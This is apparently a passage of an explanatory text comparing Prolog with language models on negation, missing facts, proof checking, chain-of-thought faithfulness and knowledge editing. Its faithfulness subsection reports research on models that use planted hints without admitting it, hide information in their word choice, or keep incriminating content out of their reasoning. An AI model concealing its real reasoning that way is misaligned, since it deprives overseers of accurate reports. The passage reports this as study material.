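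A language model can get every step right and still give the wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model made an error in carrying out a simple procedure on text, mostly among the smallest models. In 42 of them, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. In SLD resolution, the answer consists of the substitutions made during the derivation, so the two can't differ.

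A model may also express doubt, but its doubt is an unreliable sign of error. Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of the cases they got wrong, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not count hedging in correct answers, so these figures don't show whether hedged answers are more likely to be wrong.

Faults are also easier to repair in a Prolog program than in a language model. A Prolog program with a wrong clause gives the same wrong answer every time, and correcting the clause fixes the answer to every query that depends on it. With a language model, a user who finds one error learns little about where the next will be. In Kelly's test, a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail a close variant, and when a leading model failed any of a question's four versions, it usually failed just one.

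## Negation and facts that are not stated

The family program mentions Dee once, as Cal's child. If we ask Prolog whether Dee is a parent, with the query `?- parent(dee,W).`, it returns "false". But Dee may have children whom the programmer never entered, and a person who had read only the program's five clauses might well answer "I don't know".

### False, not provable and unknown

*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) defines a statement as *true* if it follows from the given premises, *false* if its negation follows from them, and *unknown* if neither does. By this definition, "Dee is a parent" is unknown, because all five clauses can be true whether or not Dee has a child.

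A program of definite clauses cannot imply that an atom is false, because all its clauses are true when every ground atom is true. Pure Prolog's answer "false" therefore means "not provable". To conclude that Dee has no children, one must also assume that the program lists every parent.

In 1978 Raymond Reiter introduced the *closed-world assumption*, under which a ground atom is false if no proof of it exists. *Logic Programming and Negation* (Apt and Bol, 1994) gives a timetable as the classic example. A timetable lists every train that runs, so a traveller who finds no 9:15 train can conclude that there isn't one. But a patient whose medical notes don't mention a penicillin allergy may still have one. Under the *open-world assumption*, anything the premises don't settle stays unknown. Many datasets are complete in some respects but not others, and a *local closed-world assumption* treats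 missing facts as false only for the relations on an explicit list.

### Negation as failure

In *Negation as Failure* (1978), the computer scientist Keith Clark proposed an inference rule that lets a program conclude "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. Prolog writes this as `\+`. When it reaches the condition `\+ A`, it searches separately for a proof of A. If it finds one, `\+ A` fails. If every branch of the search ends in failure, `\+ A` succeeds. SLD resolution with this addition is called SLDNF resolution.

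A programmer can define the same operation with a cut:

```
not(G) :- call(G), !, fail.
not(G).
```

Here `call(G)` runs G as a query, and `fail` is a condition that always fails. If G succeeds, the cut discards the second clause and `fail` makes the whole attempt fail. If G fails, Prolog never reaches the cut, moves on to the second clause and succeeds.

With this operator the family program can define who has no children:

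```
person(ann).  person(bob).  person(cal).  person(dee).
childless(X) :- person(X), \+ parent(X,_).
```

The underscore is a variable whose value doesn't matter, so the last condition means X has no child. For `?- childless(W).`, Prolog first sets X to Ann. It finds `parent(ann,bob)`, so the negated condition fails and Prolog backtracks. Bob and Cal fail in the same way. No fact matches `parent(dee,_)`, so Prolog returns Dee.

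That answer does not follow from the clauses alone, but Keith Clark showed that it follows from a stronger set of premises, the program's *completion*. The completion combines all the clauses for a relation into one "if and only if" statement and adds that different names stand for different people. For the parent facts, the statement is that X is a parent of Y if and only if the pair is Ann and Bob, Bob and Cal, or Cal and Dee. Since Dee is not Ann, Bob or Cal, she is not a parent.

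Negation as failure is weaker than the closed-world assumption. In the one-line program `p :- p.`, there is no proof of `p`, so `p` is false under the closed-world assumption. Prolog loops and concludes nothing, and the completion, "p if and only if p", doesn't determine whether `p` is true or false. Without tabling, the version of the ancestor program that loops never answers `?- \+ ancestor(dee,ann).` either. Prolog could not apply the full closed-world assumption, because no procedure can detect in every case that an atom has no proof.

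### When the variable has no value yet

Suppose a programmer defines a bachelor as a man who is not married:

```
male(tom).
male(bob).
married(bob).
bachelor(X) :- \+ married(X), male(X).
```

Tom is a bachelor, and `?- bachelor(tom).` returns "true". But `?- bachelor(W).`, which searches for any bachelor, returns "false". Prolog works from left to right, so it reaches `\+ married(X)` before X has a value. The separate search looks for anyone who is married and finds Bob, so the negated condition fails and Prolog never gets to the list of men.

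Swapping the conditions solves the problem:

```
bachelor(X) :- male(X), \+ married(X).
```

Now Prolog sets X to Tom, fails to prove `married(tom)`, and returns Tom. If the user asks for another answer, it tries Bob, proves `married(bob)` and returns "false". In a pure program, a bad order can make Prolog loop but not answer wrongly, whereas with `\+` it can make Prolog return "false" when the answer is yes.

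Apt and Bol give a similar program, in which a number is positive if it is not zero. Prolog proves that particular numbers are positive but also answers that there are no positive numbers, so they conclude that it is not sound in this respect. Keith Clark's remedy was to let the procedure select a negated condition only when it contains no variables. A derivation then gets stuck if only negated conditions with variables remain. Logicians call this *floundering*, and no procedure can predict it in every case. A stricter rule prevents floundering by requiring every variable in a clause to appear in a condition without a negation. Standard Prolog enforces neither rule. The Quintus Prolog manual, in *"is-not-provable" vs. "is-not-true"*, advises programmers to list the candidates first and then test each one. It also describes a library version of `not` that warns the user when it would give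 a wrong answer.

### A rule that depends on its own failure

No reordering helps with this program:

```
p :- \+ p.
```

Given the clause `p :- \+ p`, Prolog can prove `p` only by failing to prove `p`, so each search for `p` starts another, without end. The clause's completion is "p if and only if not p", a contradiction, from which anything follows. These problems arise from treating "not" as failure to prove. In ordinary logic, the clause is consistent and implies `p`, because if `p` were false, the condition would hold and `p` would be true.

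Programmers can accidentally write a rule that makes a predicate depend on its own negation. If a barber shaves everyone who doesn't shave himself, the rule is `shaves(barber,X) :- person(X), \+ shaves(X,X).` Once the barber is also listed as a person, the program implies that he shaves himself if and only if he doesn't.

Logicians have responded in several ways, the strictest of which is to allow only *stratified* programs, in which no relation depends on itself through a negation. The relations fall into layers, and each `\+` refers only to a lower layer. In the family program, `person` and `parent` are in the bottom layer, and `childless` is in the one above. Forward chaining can finish one layer before it starts the next, so what is "not provable" is settled before any rule uses it. The barber rule isn't stratified, because `shaves` depends on its own negation.

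The *well-founded semantics*, which Allen Van Gelder and colleagues defined in 1988, applies to any program and adds a third value, "unknown". An atom is false if it could be supported only by itself or by other atoms that are false for the same reason, so the program `p :- p.` makes `p` false. In `p :- \+ p.`, `p` is unknown. If true is 1, false is 0, unknown is ½, and "not" subtracts a value from 1, then ½ is the only value that equals its own negation. Some Prolog systems compute these values by tabling. SWI-Prolog's *wfs.pl* library, for example, returns an answer together with any unknown goals that its proof relied on.

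Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz proposed another approach, *stable models*, in 1988. The idea is to guess which atoms are true and check the guess against the rules. The check deletes every rule with a negated condition that the guess makes false, then removes the negated conditions from the remaining rules. The resulting program has no negation, so it has a least Herbrand model, and the guess is stable if it equals that model. For `p :- \+ p.`, guessing that `p` is false leaves the fact `p`, and guessing that it is true leaves no rules, so neither guess is stable.

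| Program | Prolog | Completion | Well-founded semantics | Stable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `p :- p.` | Loops | Leaves `p` open | `p` is false | One, with `p` false |
| `p :- \+ p.` | Loops | Contradiction | `p` is unknown | None |
| `a :- \+ b.` and `b :- \+ a.` | Loops | One of `a` and `b` is true, the other false | Both are unknown | Two, one with only `a` true and one with only `b` true |

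For stratified programs, the well-founded and stable readings agree. For other programs they can differ widely, and Apt and Bol wrote of their survey that "no unified picture emerges". Having several stable models can be useful in *answer set programming*, where the programmer writes the rules of a puzzle so that each stable model is one solution. The eight queens puzzle, for example, has 92 solutions.

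Answer set programming has a second kind of negation, *strong negation*, for statements known to be false. The computer scientist John McCarthy's example is a school bus that may cross the railway if no train is coming. With negation as failure, the bus crosses whenever the program has no information about a train. With strong negation, it crosses only if the program can establish that no train is coming.

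### New facts can withdraw conclusions

Pure Prolog is *monotonic*, which means that new clauses never cancel a conclusion. Negation as failure is not monotonic. For example, once the programmer adds `parent(dee,eve).`, Prolog no longer derives `childless(dee)`.

This makes it possible to write rules with exceptions. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* describes a program that helps a customer choose a holiday resort. It assumes that a resort is away from the beach unless told otherwise, and that guests at a beach resort can swim unless something is abnormal. An enclosed bay near a big city counts as abnormal, except in British Columbia. As the program receives more facts, its conclusions change:

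| Facts so far | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | The resort is away from the beach |
| On the beach | Guests can swim |
| On the beach, in an enclosed bay, near a big city | The program no longer concludes that guests can swim |
| The same, and in British Columbia | Guests can swim |

Apt and Bol distinguish between negative conclusions drawn from complete information and guesses made from incomplete information. If a timetable is complete, any service it does not list does not run, and a person could in principle write out all of these negative facts. A program that concludes by default that a bird can fly, unless it has information that the bird is a penguin, may be wrong because that information may be missing.

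Negation also makes gaps in the data more harmful. In a pure program, a missing fact can only prevent Prolog from reaching some conclusions, but with `\+` it can also lead to false ones. If the programmer misspells the fact `parent(cal,dee)`, Prolog derives that Cal is childless.

### How language models treat missing facts

A language model has no operator like `\+` with a fixed meaning. It learns from its training text how people use "not" and what they conclude when a fact isn't stated, and the prompt can change its interpretation for a particular question. In ordinary English, people sometimes treat an unstated fact as false and sometimes as unknown. They take a name missing from a guest list as evidence that the person isn't invited, but they don't assume that someone has no allergies because none were mentioned. The models that Peter Clark and colleagues trained in 2020 learned the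 closed-world reading, because their training answers marked every statement that couldn't be derived as false.

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests whether models can switch readings on request. In one scenario, a service may go into production if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. The records show that it passed the tests and contain nothing about approval. When a model is asked whether the service may go into production, the correct answer is "unknown" under the open-world assumption and "false" under the closed-world assumption. Under the local assumption, it depends on whether the prompt lists the relation in the question as complete. The benchmark has 320 scenarios and asks about each under all three assumptions, always stating in the prompt which one applies. In 128 scenarios the facts settle the answer regardless of the assumption,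 and in the other 192 the answer depends on it.

The last two columns of this table cover questions under the local assumption whose answer was missing from the facts.

| Model | All 960 questions | All three answers right, 192 scenarios | Relation listed as complete (answer "false") | Relation not listed (answer "unknown") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
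| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |

Llama 4 Scout did barely better overall than a program that applied one assumption to every question, which would score 70% on the full set and get none of the 192 scenarios entirely right. Under the local assumption, the only mistake the two DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium made was to answer "unknown" when the prompt had declared the relation complete. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding* distinguishes this cautious "unknown" from a genuine one, where the premises leave the matter open. It also notes that a model may contradict itself when asked about a statement and its negation in separate prompts. Prolog can't do that with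 a goal whose search ends, since `\+ A` succeeds exactly when A fails.

Belardinelli and colleagues then had models respond to the same scenarios by approving a request, denying it or asking for more information. When the correct action was to deny, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked for more information 22% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 46%. In a further test, where facts came from one complete source and one incomplete source, DeepSeek V4 Flash made the opposite mistake, treating a fact missing from the incomplete source as false in 30% of cases. A third test changed the list of complete relations during a conversation. When every relation became complete, nearly all the models correctly changed their answer from "unknown" to "false". The list then became shorter but still included the relation in question, so the answer should have stayed "false". Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" in 97% of these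 conversations, Mistral Small in 79%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 4%.

Llama 4 Maverick, released in 2025, beat newer models and made almost no mistakes, so the questions were clear enough to answer. The six models tested did not include the strongest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A script generated all the scenarios from templates, so the results do not show how models treat missing facts in ordinary documents.

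Prolog treats every missing fact as not provable, so it does no better unless a programmer writes the distinction down. For goals without variables, this takes a list of complete relations and three clauses:

```
complete(parent(_,_)).
answer(G,true)    :- call(G), !.
answer(G,false)   :- complete(G), !.
answer(_,unknown).
```

With these clauses added to the family program, `?- answer(parent(dee,cal),A).` gives "false" because the parent relation is on the list, and `?- answer(person(eve),A).` gives "unknown" because `person` is not. As with the faulty `max` program, the result in the query must be an unbound variable, because the cuts make the clauses unreliable for checking a given answer.

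Small models trained specifically on three-way questions also have trouble with "unknown". *Are you Talking Logic to Me?* (2026) suggests that it may be the hardest of the three labels because a model can neither confirm nor refute the conclusion. In its experiments, models did best on that label when given the problem in both English and a compact logical notation.

### An unusual "not"

*PrologMCP* compares models that reason in English with models that write a Prolog program and run it. Its test problems come from PARARULE-Plus, a computer-generated collection of facts about people and animals and rules such as "If someone is not strong then they are bad". Each problem ends in a true-or-false question that takes two to five steps of reasoning.

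PARARULE-Plus gives "not" two meanings. In a question, "not dull" means that "dull" is neither stated nor derivable. In the condition of a rule, it means only that "dull" is not among the initial facts, even if the rules later derive it. Prolog's `\+` means "neither stated nor derivable" in both questions and rule conditions.

In one problem, Charlie is not described as dull at the start, but other rules imply that he is. The rules also include "if someone is not dull then they are kind" and "if someone is kind then they are smart". Is Charlie smart? In a reduced version with an invented starting fact, that Charlie is slow, the problem looks like this in Prolog:

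```
slow(charlie).
initially(slow,charlie).
dull(X)  :- slow(X).
kind(X)  :- \+ initially(dull,X).
smart(X) :- kind(X).
```

The relation `initially` records the starting facts separately. To prove `smart(charlie)`, Prolog must prove `kind(charlie)` and then `\+ initially(dull,charlie)`. No fact matches `initially(dull,charlie)`, so the negated condition succeeds and Prolog returns "true", the correct answer in PARARULE-Plus. If the condition were `\+ dull(X)`, Prolog would derive that Charlie is dull from the fact that he is slow, so the condition would fail and the answer would be "false". On the original problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the intended reading, while OpenAI's o4-mini derived that Charlie is dull and answered "false". The prompt for both models included the instruction to check "not" in rules only against the starting facts.

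The researchers tested each model family in three ways on 400 ordinary problems, half of them with "not" in the rules. The models answered directly, reasoned at length first, or wrote a Prolog program and a query for the PrologMCP server to run. For OpenAI, GPT-4.1 answered directly and wrote the Prolog, and o4-mini did the reasoning.

| Method | Accuracy | With "not" in the rules | Without | Tokens per question | Seconds per question |
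|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 98.8% | 97.5% | 100% | 849 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 957 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Prolog | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1,426 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 76.2% | 67.0% | 85.5% | 655 | 1.0 |
| o4-mini, reasoning | 99.8% | 99.5% | 100% | 1,548 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4.1, Prolog | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1,189 | 4.2 |

Writing Prolog helped GPT-4.1 most. Claude gained little, partly because it sometimes wrote out its reasoning even when told to answer in one word. Ordinary negation as failure would give the wrong answer on only 6 of the 400 problems and loop on another 15. All five of Claude's errors in direct answers were on those 21 problems, as was o4-mini's single error. Only 3 of GPT-4.1's 95 errors were, so it evidently had trouble with more than the unusual "not".

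The researchers then collected 200 problems on which ordinary negation as failure would give the wrong answer or loop, 100 of them needing four steps and 100 needing five.

| Method | Accuracy | Four steps | Five steps | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 95% | 91% | 99% | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Prolog | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6.2 |
| o4-mini, reasoning | 94% | 94% | 94% | 11.9 |
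| GPT-4.1, Prolog | 99% | 98% | 100% | 3.1 |

The reasoning models made 10 and 12 errors, compared with none and 2 for the models that wrote Prolog. Longer problems were no harder for the reasoning models, so derivation length does not explain their errors. *PrologMCP* attributes the errors to models falling back on the usual reading of "not" despite their instructions.

The scores on the 200 harder problems are harder to interpret because the correct answer to all of them is "false". Prolog also often returns "false" when a translation has a missing or misspelled fact, so a faulty translation could still be marked correct. The perfect scores on the 400 ordinary problems suggest that faulty translations were rare, but the scores on the harder problems can't confirm this.

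The more serious limitation is that the two groups of models received different kinds of help in their prompts. The reasoning models received an explanation in words of the two meanings of "not", with examples and a procedure to follow. The models that wrote Prolog received the exact code. Their prompt told them to record every starting fact a second time with `initially`, to write every negated condition in a rule as `\+ initially(...)`, and not to think about whether a rule could derive the property. It also showed the ordinary form, marked as wrong. The prompt therefore already contained the translation of the unusual "not" into Prolog, and the models only had to copy the pattern. Prolog then applied it without error at every step, while the reasoning models sometimes lost track of the convention. No model had to write Prolog from the explanation in words alone, so we don't know whether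 one would have worked out the encoding itself.

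## Checking and correcting the reasoning

When Prolog or a language model gives a wrong answer, someone has to find the faulty step and fix it. They can do that only if they can see the steps, those steps produced the answer, and they can predict what changing one will do. A system can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, a language model that writes out a derivation may have reached its answer another way.

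### Printing a proof

Prolog normally returns only "true" or the values of some variables, but a Prolog program can inspect its own clauses. The built-in `clause(G,B)` finds a clause whose conclusion unifies with G and gives its conditions as B, or `true` if the clause is a fact. A *meta-interpreter*, which is an interpreter for Prolog written in Prolog, can use `clause` to run a query and record the proof. The one below adapts a version from the University of Auckland's lecture notes *Meta Interpreters* (2001).

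```
prove(true, true) :- !.
prove((A,B), (P,Q)) :- !, prove(A,P), prove(B,Q).
prove(G, because(G,P)) :- clause(G,B), prove(B,P).
```

The last clause finds a program clause for the goal G, proves its conditions, and stores G together with their proof. For `?- prove(ancestor(ann,dee), P).`, P is a nested term with the following structure. The notes on the right give the clause numbers and values.

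```
ancestor(ann,dee)          clause 5 with Z = bob
├─ parent(ann,bob)         clause 1
└─ ancestor(bob,dee)       clause 5 with Z = cal
   ├─ parent(bob,cal)      clause 2
   └─ ancestor(cal,dee)    clause 4
      └─ parent(cal,dee)   clause 3
```

A reader can check each line separately. Putting Ann, Dee and Bob into clause 5 gives the conditions `parent(ann,bob)` and `ancestor(bob,dee)`, which are the two lines directly below the top one. If the second of these were `ancestor(cal,dee)`, the check would fail, because Z would have to be both Bob and Cal.

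The same three clauses also check proofs. If the second argument of `prove` is a finished tree instead of a variable, the query succeeds only if every line of the tree fits a clause. This takes almost no search, because the tree supplies the names. A proof that took Prolog millions of steps to find may have only a few lines to check. The checker still runs on a large Prolog system, but it is short enough to rewrite in another language as an independent check.

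The textbook section *Implementing Knowledge-Based Systems* uses a similar tree to answer "how" questions. The user picks a line, and the program shows the lines that support it. Arithmetic tests have no clauses defining them, so the tree marks them as built-in.

### What a proof tree leaves out

A tree shows that a conclusion follows from the clauses, whether or not the clauses are true. With the mistaken fact `parent(dee,ann).` in the program, `prove` builds a valid tree for `ancestor(ann,ann)`. The tree still helps to find the mistake. Its steps are valid but its conclusion is false, so at least one of the four facts and two rules it uses must be false.

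*Declarative diagnosis* makes this search systematic. A person starts at the false line at the top and moves down to a false line whose supporting lines are all true. The clause used to derive that line is faulty. *The Prolog debugger and declarative programming* (2019) points out that Prolog's standard debugger instead shows the order in which the system runs goals, so the programmer has to think about execution rather than truth. Declarative diagnosis never caught on, possibly because programmers often don't know exactly which atoms ought to be true.

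Failed queries are harder to explain than successful ones. Poole, Mackworth and Goebel (1998), in *Computational Intelligence*, describe their proof-tree browser as useful for "programs that succeed". When a query fails, `prove` fails too and returns no tree, so an explanation has to cover every branch of the search. Suppose the programmer misspells the fact `parent(cal,dee)`. The query `?- ancestor(ann,dee).` then leads to four goals that fail: `parent(ann,dee)`, `parent(bob,dee)`, `parent(cal,dee)` and `parent(cal,Z)`. Adding any one of the first three as a fact would make the query succeed, and the search doesn't show that only the third was meant to be there.

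Cuts can make a successful proof misleading. With the faulty `max` program, `?- max(3,1,M).` correctly returns 3, but the whole proof is one line, the false clause `max(X,Y,X).` The answer is right only because the test `3 =< 1` failed in the clause above, and a proof tree doesn't record failed attempts. Side effects can also change the result of a check. If a clause reads a file or changes the program while it runs, a tree that passes now may fail later.

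### Thousands of rules

A person can read any single rule but may not be able to foresee what thousands of them do together. The best-known case is XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure the computers its customers ordered. According to Middlesex University's lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, and it saved the company an estimated $25 million a year. But *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years, that about half of them changed every year, and that changing it was getting harder. The company developed a new rule language, RIME, and started rewriting the system in it.

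XCON, which was not written in Prolog, had rules that worked forwards and changed a shared memory, so the effect of one rule depended on which others had already run. Pure Prolog avoids that problem, although a new clause for a relation still affects every rule that uses the relation. In a thesis on the claim that rules are convenient to modify, Bottaci (1985) concluded that they are neither easier nor harder to extend than other ways of representing knowledge, and that ease of extension depends on how well the knowledge is organised.

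### Whether the written steps produced the answer

The proof tree from `prove` records the inferences that produced the answer. A language model's chain of thought is not guaranteed to show how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a chain *faithful* if it does, and they often test this by planting a hint in the question.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 put biasing features into prompts. In some prompts the position of the correct answer followed a pattern across the worked examples, and others attributed an answer to an authority. These features influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. In 2025 Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the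 time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a larger version with 12 models whose parameters are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times with the five text hints. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain had openly relied on the hint.

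| Hint | Influenced answers whose chain acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% |

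The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures depend heavily on the judging method. A second method, which looked for key words and passed unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6% overall, and 98.9% for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 68.3% when Claude was the judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit.

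Users who read only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. In a rougher keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of the traces and none of the answers.

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, caution that leaving out the hint does not by itself prove that a chain is unfaithful. Hint tests also cover only one kind of failure. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three:

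- The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it. Hints can reveal this.
- Writing the tokens helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation. Researchers test for this by changing or removing steps.
- The model hides information in its choice of words. Rewording the chain and checking whether performance drops can reveal this.

They found that no leading developer reports tests for all three. Newer models are not necessarily easier to follow. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

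### Which written steps matter

Changing a written step gives more direct evidence of whether the model uses it. Suppose a model has to work out 2 × 3 + 4 and writes "6 + 4", and a researcher changes this to "7 + 4" before the model continues. If the model then writes 11, its answer came from the written step. If it writes 10, it ignored the step and worked from the question. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) uses this difference to define faithfulness, because every written step can be correct without having caused the answer.

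*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removes one step at a time from a model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. For most of the general-purpose models among the 16 tested, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary in this sense. For the reasoning model o4-mini, the figure was 74–88% on five of six tasks. A model with a low figure may still have used its steps, since it can still see the question and may work out the missing step again.

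Du, Hoyle and colleagues measured how much each step contributes without editing the text. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had small Qwen3 models solve mathematics problems, then let each model continue 50 times from every point in its chain. A step's *advantage* is

P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing from before it).

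In one geometry solution, two steps began "Alternatively, maybe" and expressed doubt about the setup. The first had no effect. The second uncovered a sign error and raised the probability of the correct final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to identify the important steps from the text alone scored above a simple baseline but well below the best achievable score.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that a model's answer often becomes fixed in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Ending the chain of reasoning there shortened it by up to 55% with negligible loss of accuracy. The later steps may look like careful checking but leave the answer's probability unchanged.

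### Checking a derivation whatever produced it

Someone who only wants to know whether a conclusion follows needs a correct derivation, even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer. Suppose a model settles on "yes" first and then writes the six-line tree for `ancestor(ann,dee)` to justify it. The conclusion still follows from the five clauses, and `prove` accepts the tree no matter how it was produced. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) also distinguishes correctness from faithfulness. A chain can be correct in every step and have no causal link to the answer, and it can also be an honest record of flawed reasoning.

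Checking a chain of reasoning works only if the chain states every step precisely. It also works less well when the answer is "this does not follow". In the PROLONG test, GPT-5.5 often answered "unprovable" correctly without finding the missing fact. A proof tree can't confirm such an answer, but a description of a situation in which all the clauses are true and the query is false can. For `ancestor(dee,ann)`, the nine atoms of the least Herbrand model describe such a situation. Checking it means going through every instance of every rule, which is much more work than checking a six-line proof.

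A valid argument also doesn't show how the system will decide other cases. If a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's low income, the argument may be sound even if the model would have accepted the same income from someone else. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found an example with GPT-5.2. The model had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, on the principle of not taking active measures, but it did swerve when the men and women were swapped.

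Mayne and colleagues therefore measured how well explanations predict behaviour. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked other models to guess each one's answer to a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

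If the guesses improve from 80% to 85% correct, for example, the score is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The models' scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every guesser to the wrong prediction.

### Looking inside the network

Since a chain of thought may not show what caused an answer, researchers also look at the computation itself. The circuits they have found in transformers come from experiments that change a model's internal state and watch the output. *Causal abstraction* turns this into a test of whether a network follows a particular algorithm:

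1. Propose an algorithm with named intermediate values, such as "the name of Dee's parent".
2. Find a map that translates the numbers in a layer into those values.
3. Run the network on one input, and replace the part of its state that stands for one value with the same part from a run on another input.
4. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give with that value changed.

The score is the share of such replacements for which the network and the algorithm agree. Nobody knows the right map in advance, so researchers usually train one to maximize the score.

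*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map between a network's internal states and an algorithm's values can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer has some state leading to each possible output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's values to be laid out in order.

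The result is plausible given the assumption that no layer loses information. If every input produces a different state, a complicated enough map can recognise the input from the state and work out the algorithm's value itself. A good fit is then no evidence about the network, because the map contains the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in practice. One task was to complete a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and then picks one. Of the language models they tested, only those with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task. With a flexible map, the algorithm fitted models of every size almost perfectly, including untrained models with random parameters. These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

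Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test informative again. In the 410-million-parameter model, a linear map came close to a perfect fit only after full training. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and other studies have found information stored nonlinearly. If no linear map fits, the network may not use the algorithm, or it may store the values nonlinearly.

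Some linear maps also seem to reveal mechanisms that don't exist. In *Parasite Features* (2026), one made it appear that a subject's gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural. The argument doesn't apply to simpler experiments such as Wu's, which copy a whole internal state from one run to another and need no trained map. *Position* (2026) lists some assumptions those experiments do make, such as that the parts a researcher copies account for every route to the answer.

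### Correcting one fact

Deleting `parent(bob,cal).` from the family program reduces its least Herbrand model from nine atoms to four. Ann is still Bob's ancestor and Cal is still Dee's, but the other four ancestor atoms disappear. In a pure program, deleting a clause never adds a conclusion, and it removes exactly the conclusions that cannot be proved without that clause. With negation as failure, a deletion can also add conclusions, and here `childless(bob)` becomes provable.

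The simplest way to correct a language model is to state the right fact in the prompt, but the correction lasts only as long as the fact stays there. Retraining the model on the fact makes the correction permanent, but may not update related facts. The model may not even be able to recall the new fact in reverse. For example, a model trained on "A is B" may fail to recall that "B is A", a failure known as the reversal curse.

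A third option is to edit the parameters directly. Methods such as ROME calculate a small change that makes the model give a new answer to one question. The RippleEdits benchmark tests how an edit affects related facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists the benchmark's six criteria, shown here for an invented edit that gives Dee a brother called Finn.

| Criterion | Example of what should hold after the edit |
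|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Dee is Finn's sister. |
| Compositionality I | The job of Dee's brother is Finn's job. |
| Compositionality II | The brother of Cal's daughter is Finn. |
| Subject aliasing | The edit also applies when a question uses Dee's full name. |
| Preservation | Dee's other brothers are still her brothers. |
| Relation specificity | Dee's birthplace has not changed. |

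In Prolog, adding a fact about Finn does not change the facts about Dee's other brothers or her birthplace, and Prolog can derive the consequences of the new fact if the program has the necessary rules. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that methods that edit a language model's parameters averaged below 50% on RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits with 10 to 15 questions each. The methods failed most often on logical generalization and compositionality, and larger models did better.

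Correcting one fact can also change others that have no logical connection to it. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes effects on other facts about the same person or thing from effects on seemingly unrelated facts that the model represents in a similar way. The second kind is harder to check for because no list of rules shows which facts to test. The paper proposes comparing the model's internal representations of pairs of facts before an edit. If two are very similar, changing one is more likely to affect the other.

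## Translating ordinary language into rules

Someone has to work out what the rules are and write them as Prolog clauses. SLD resolution guarantees that answers follow from those clauses, but it does not check whether the clauses state the rules correctly.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

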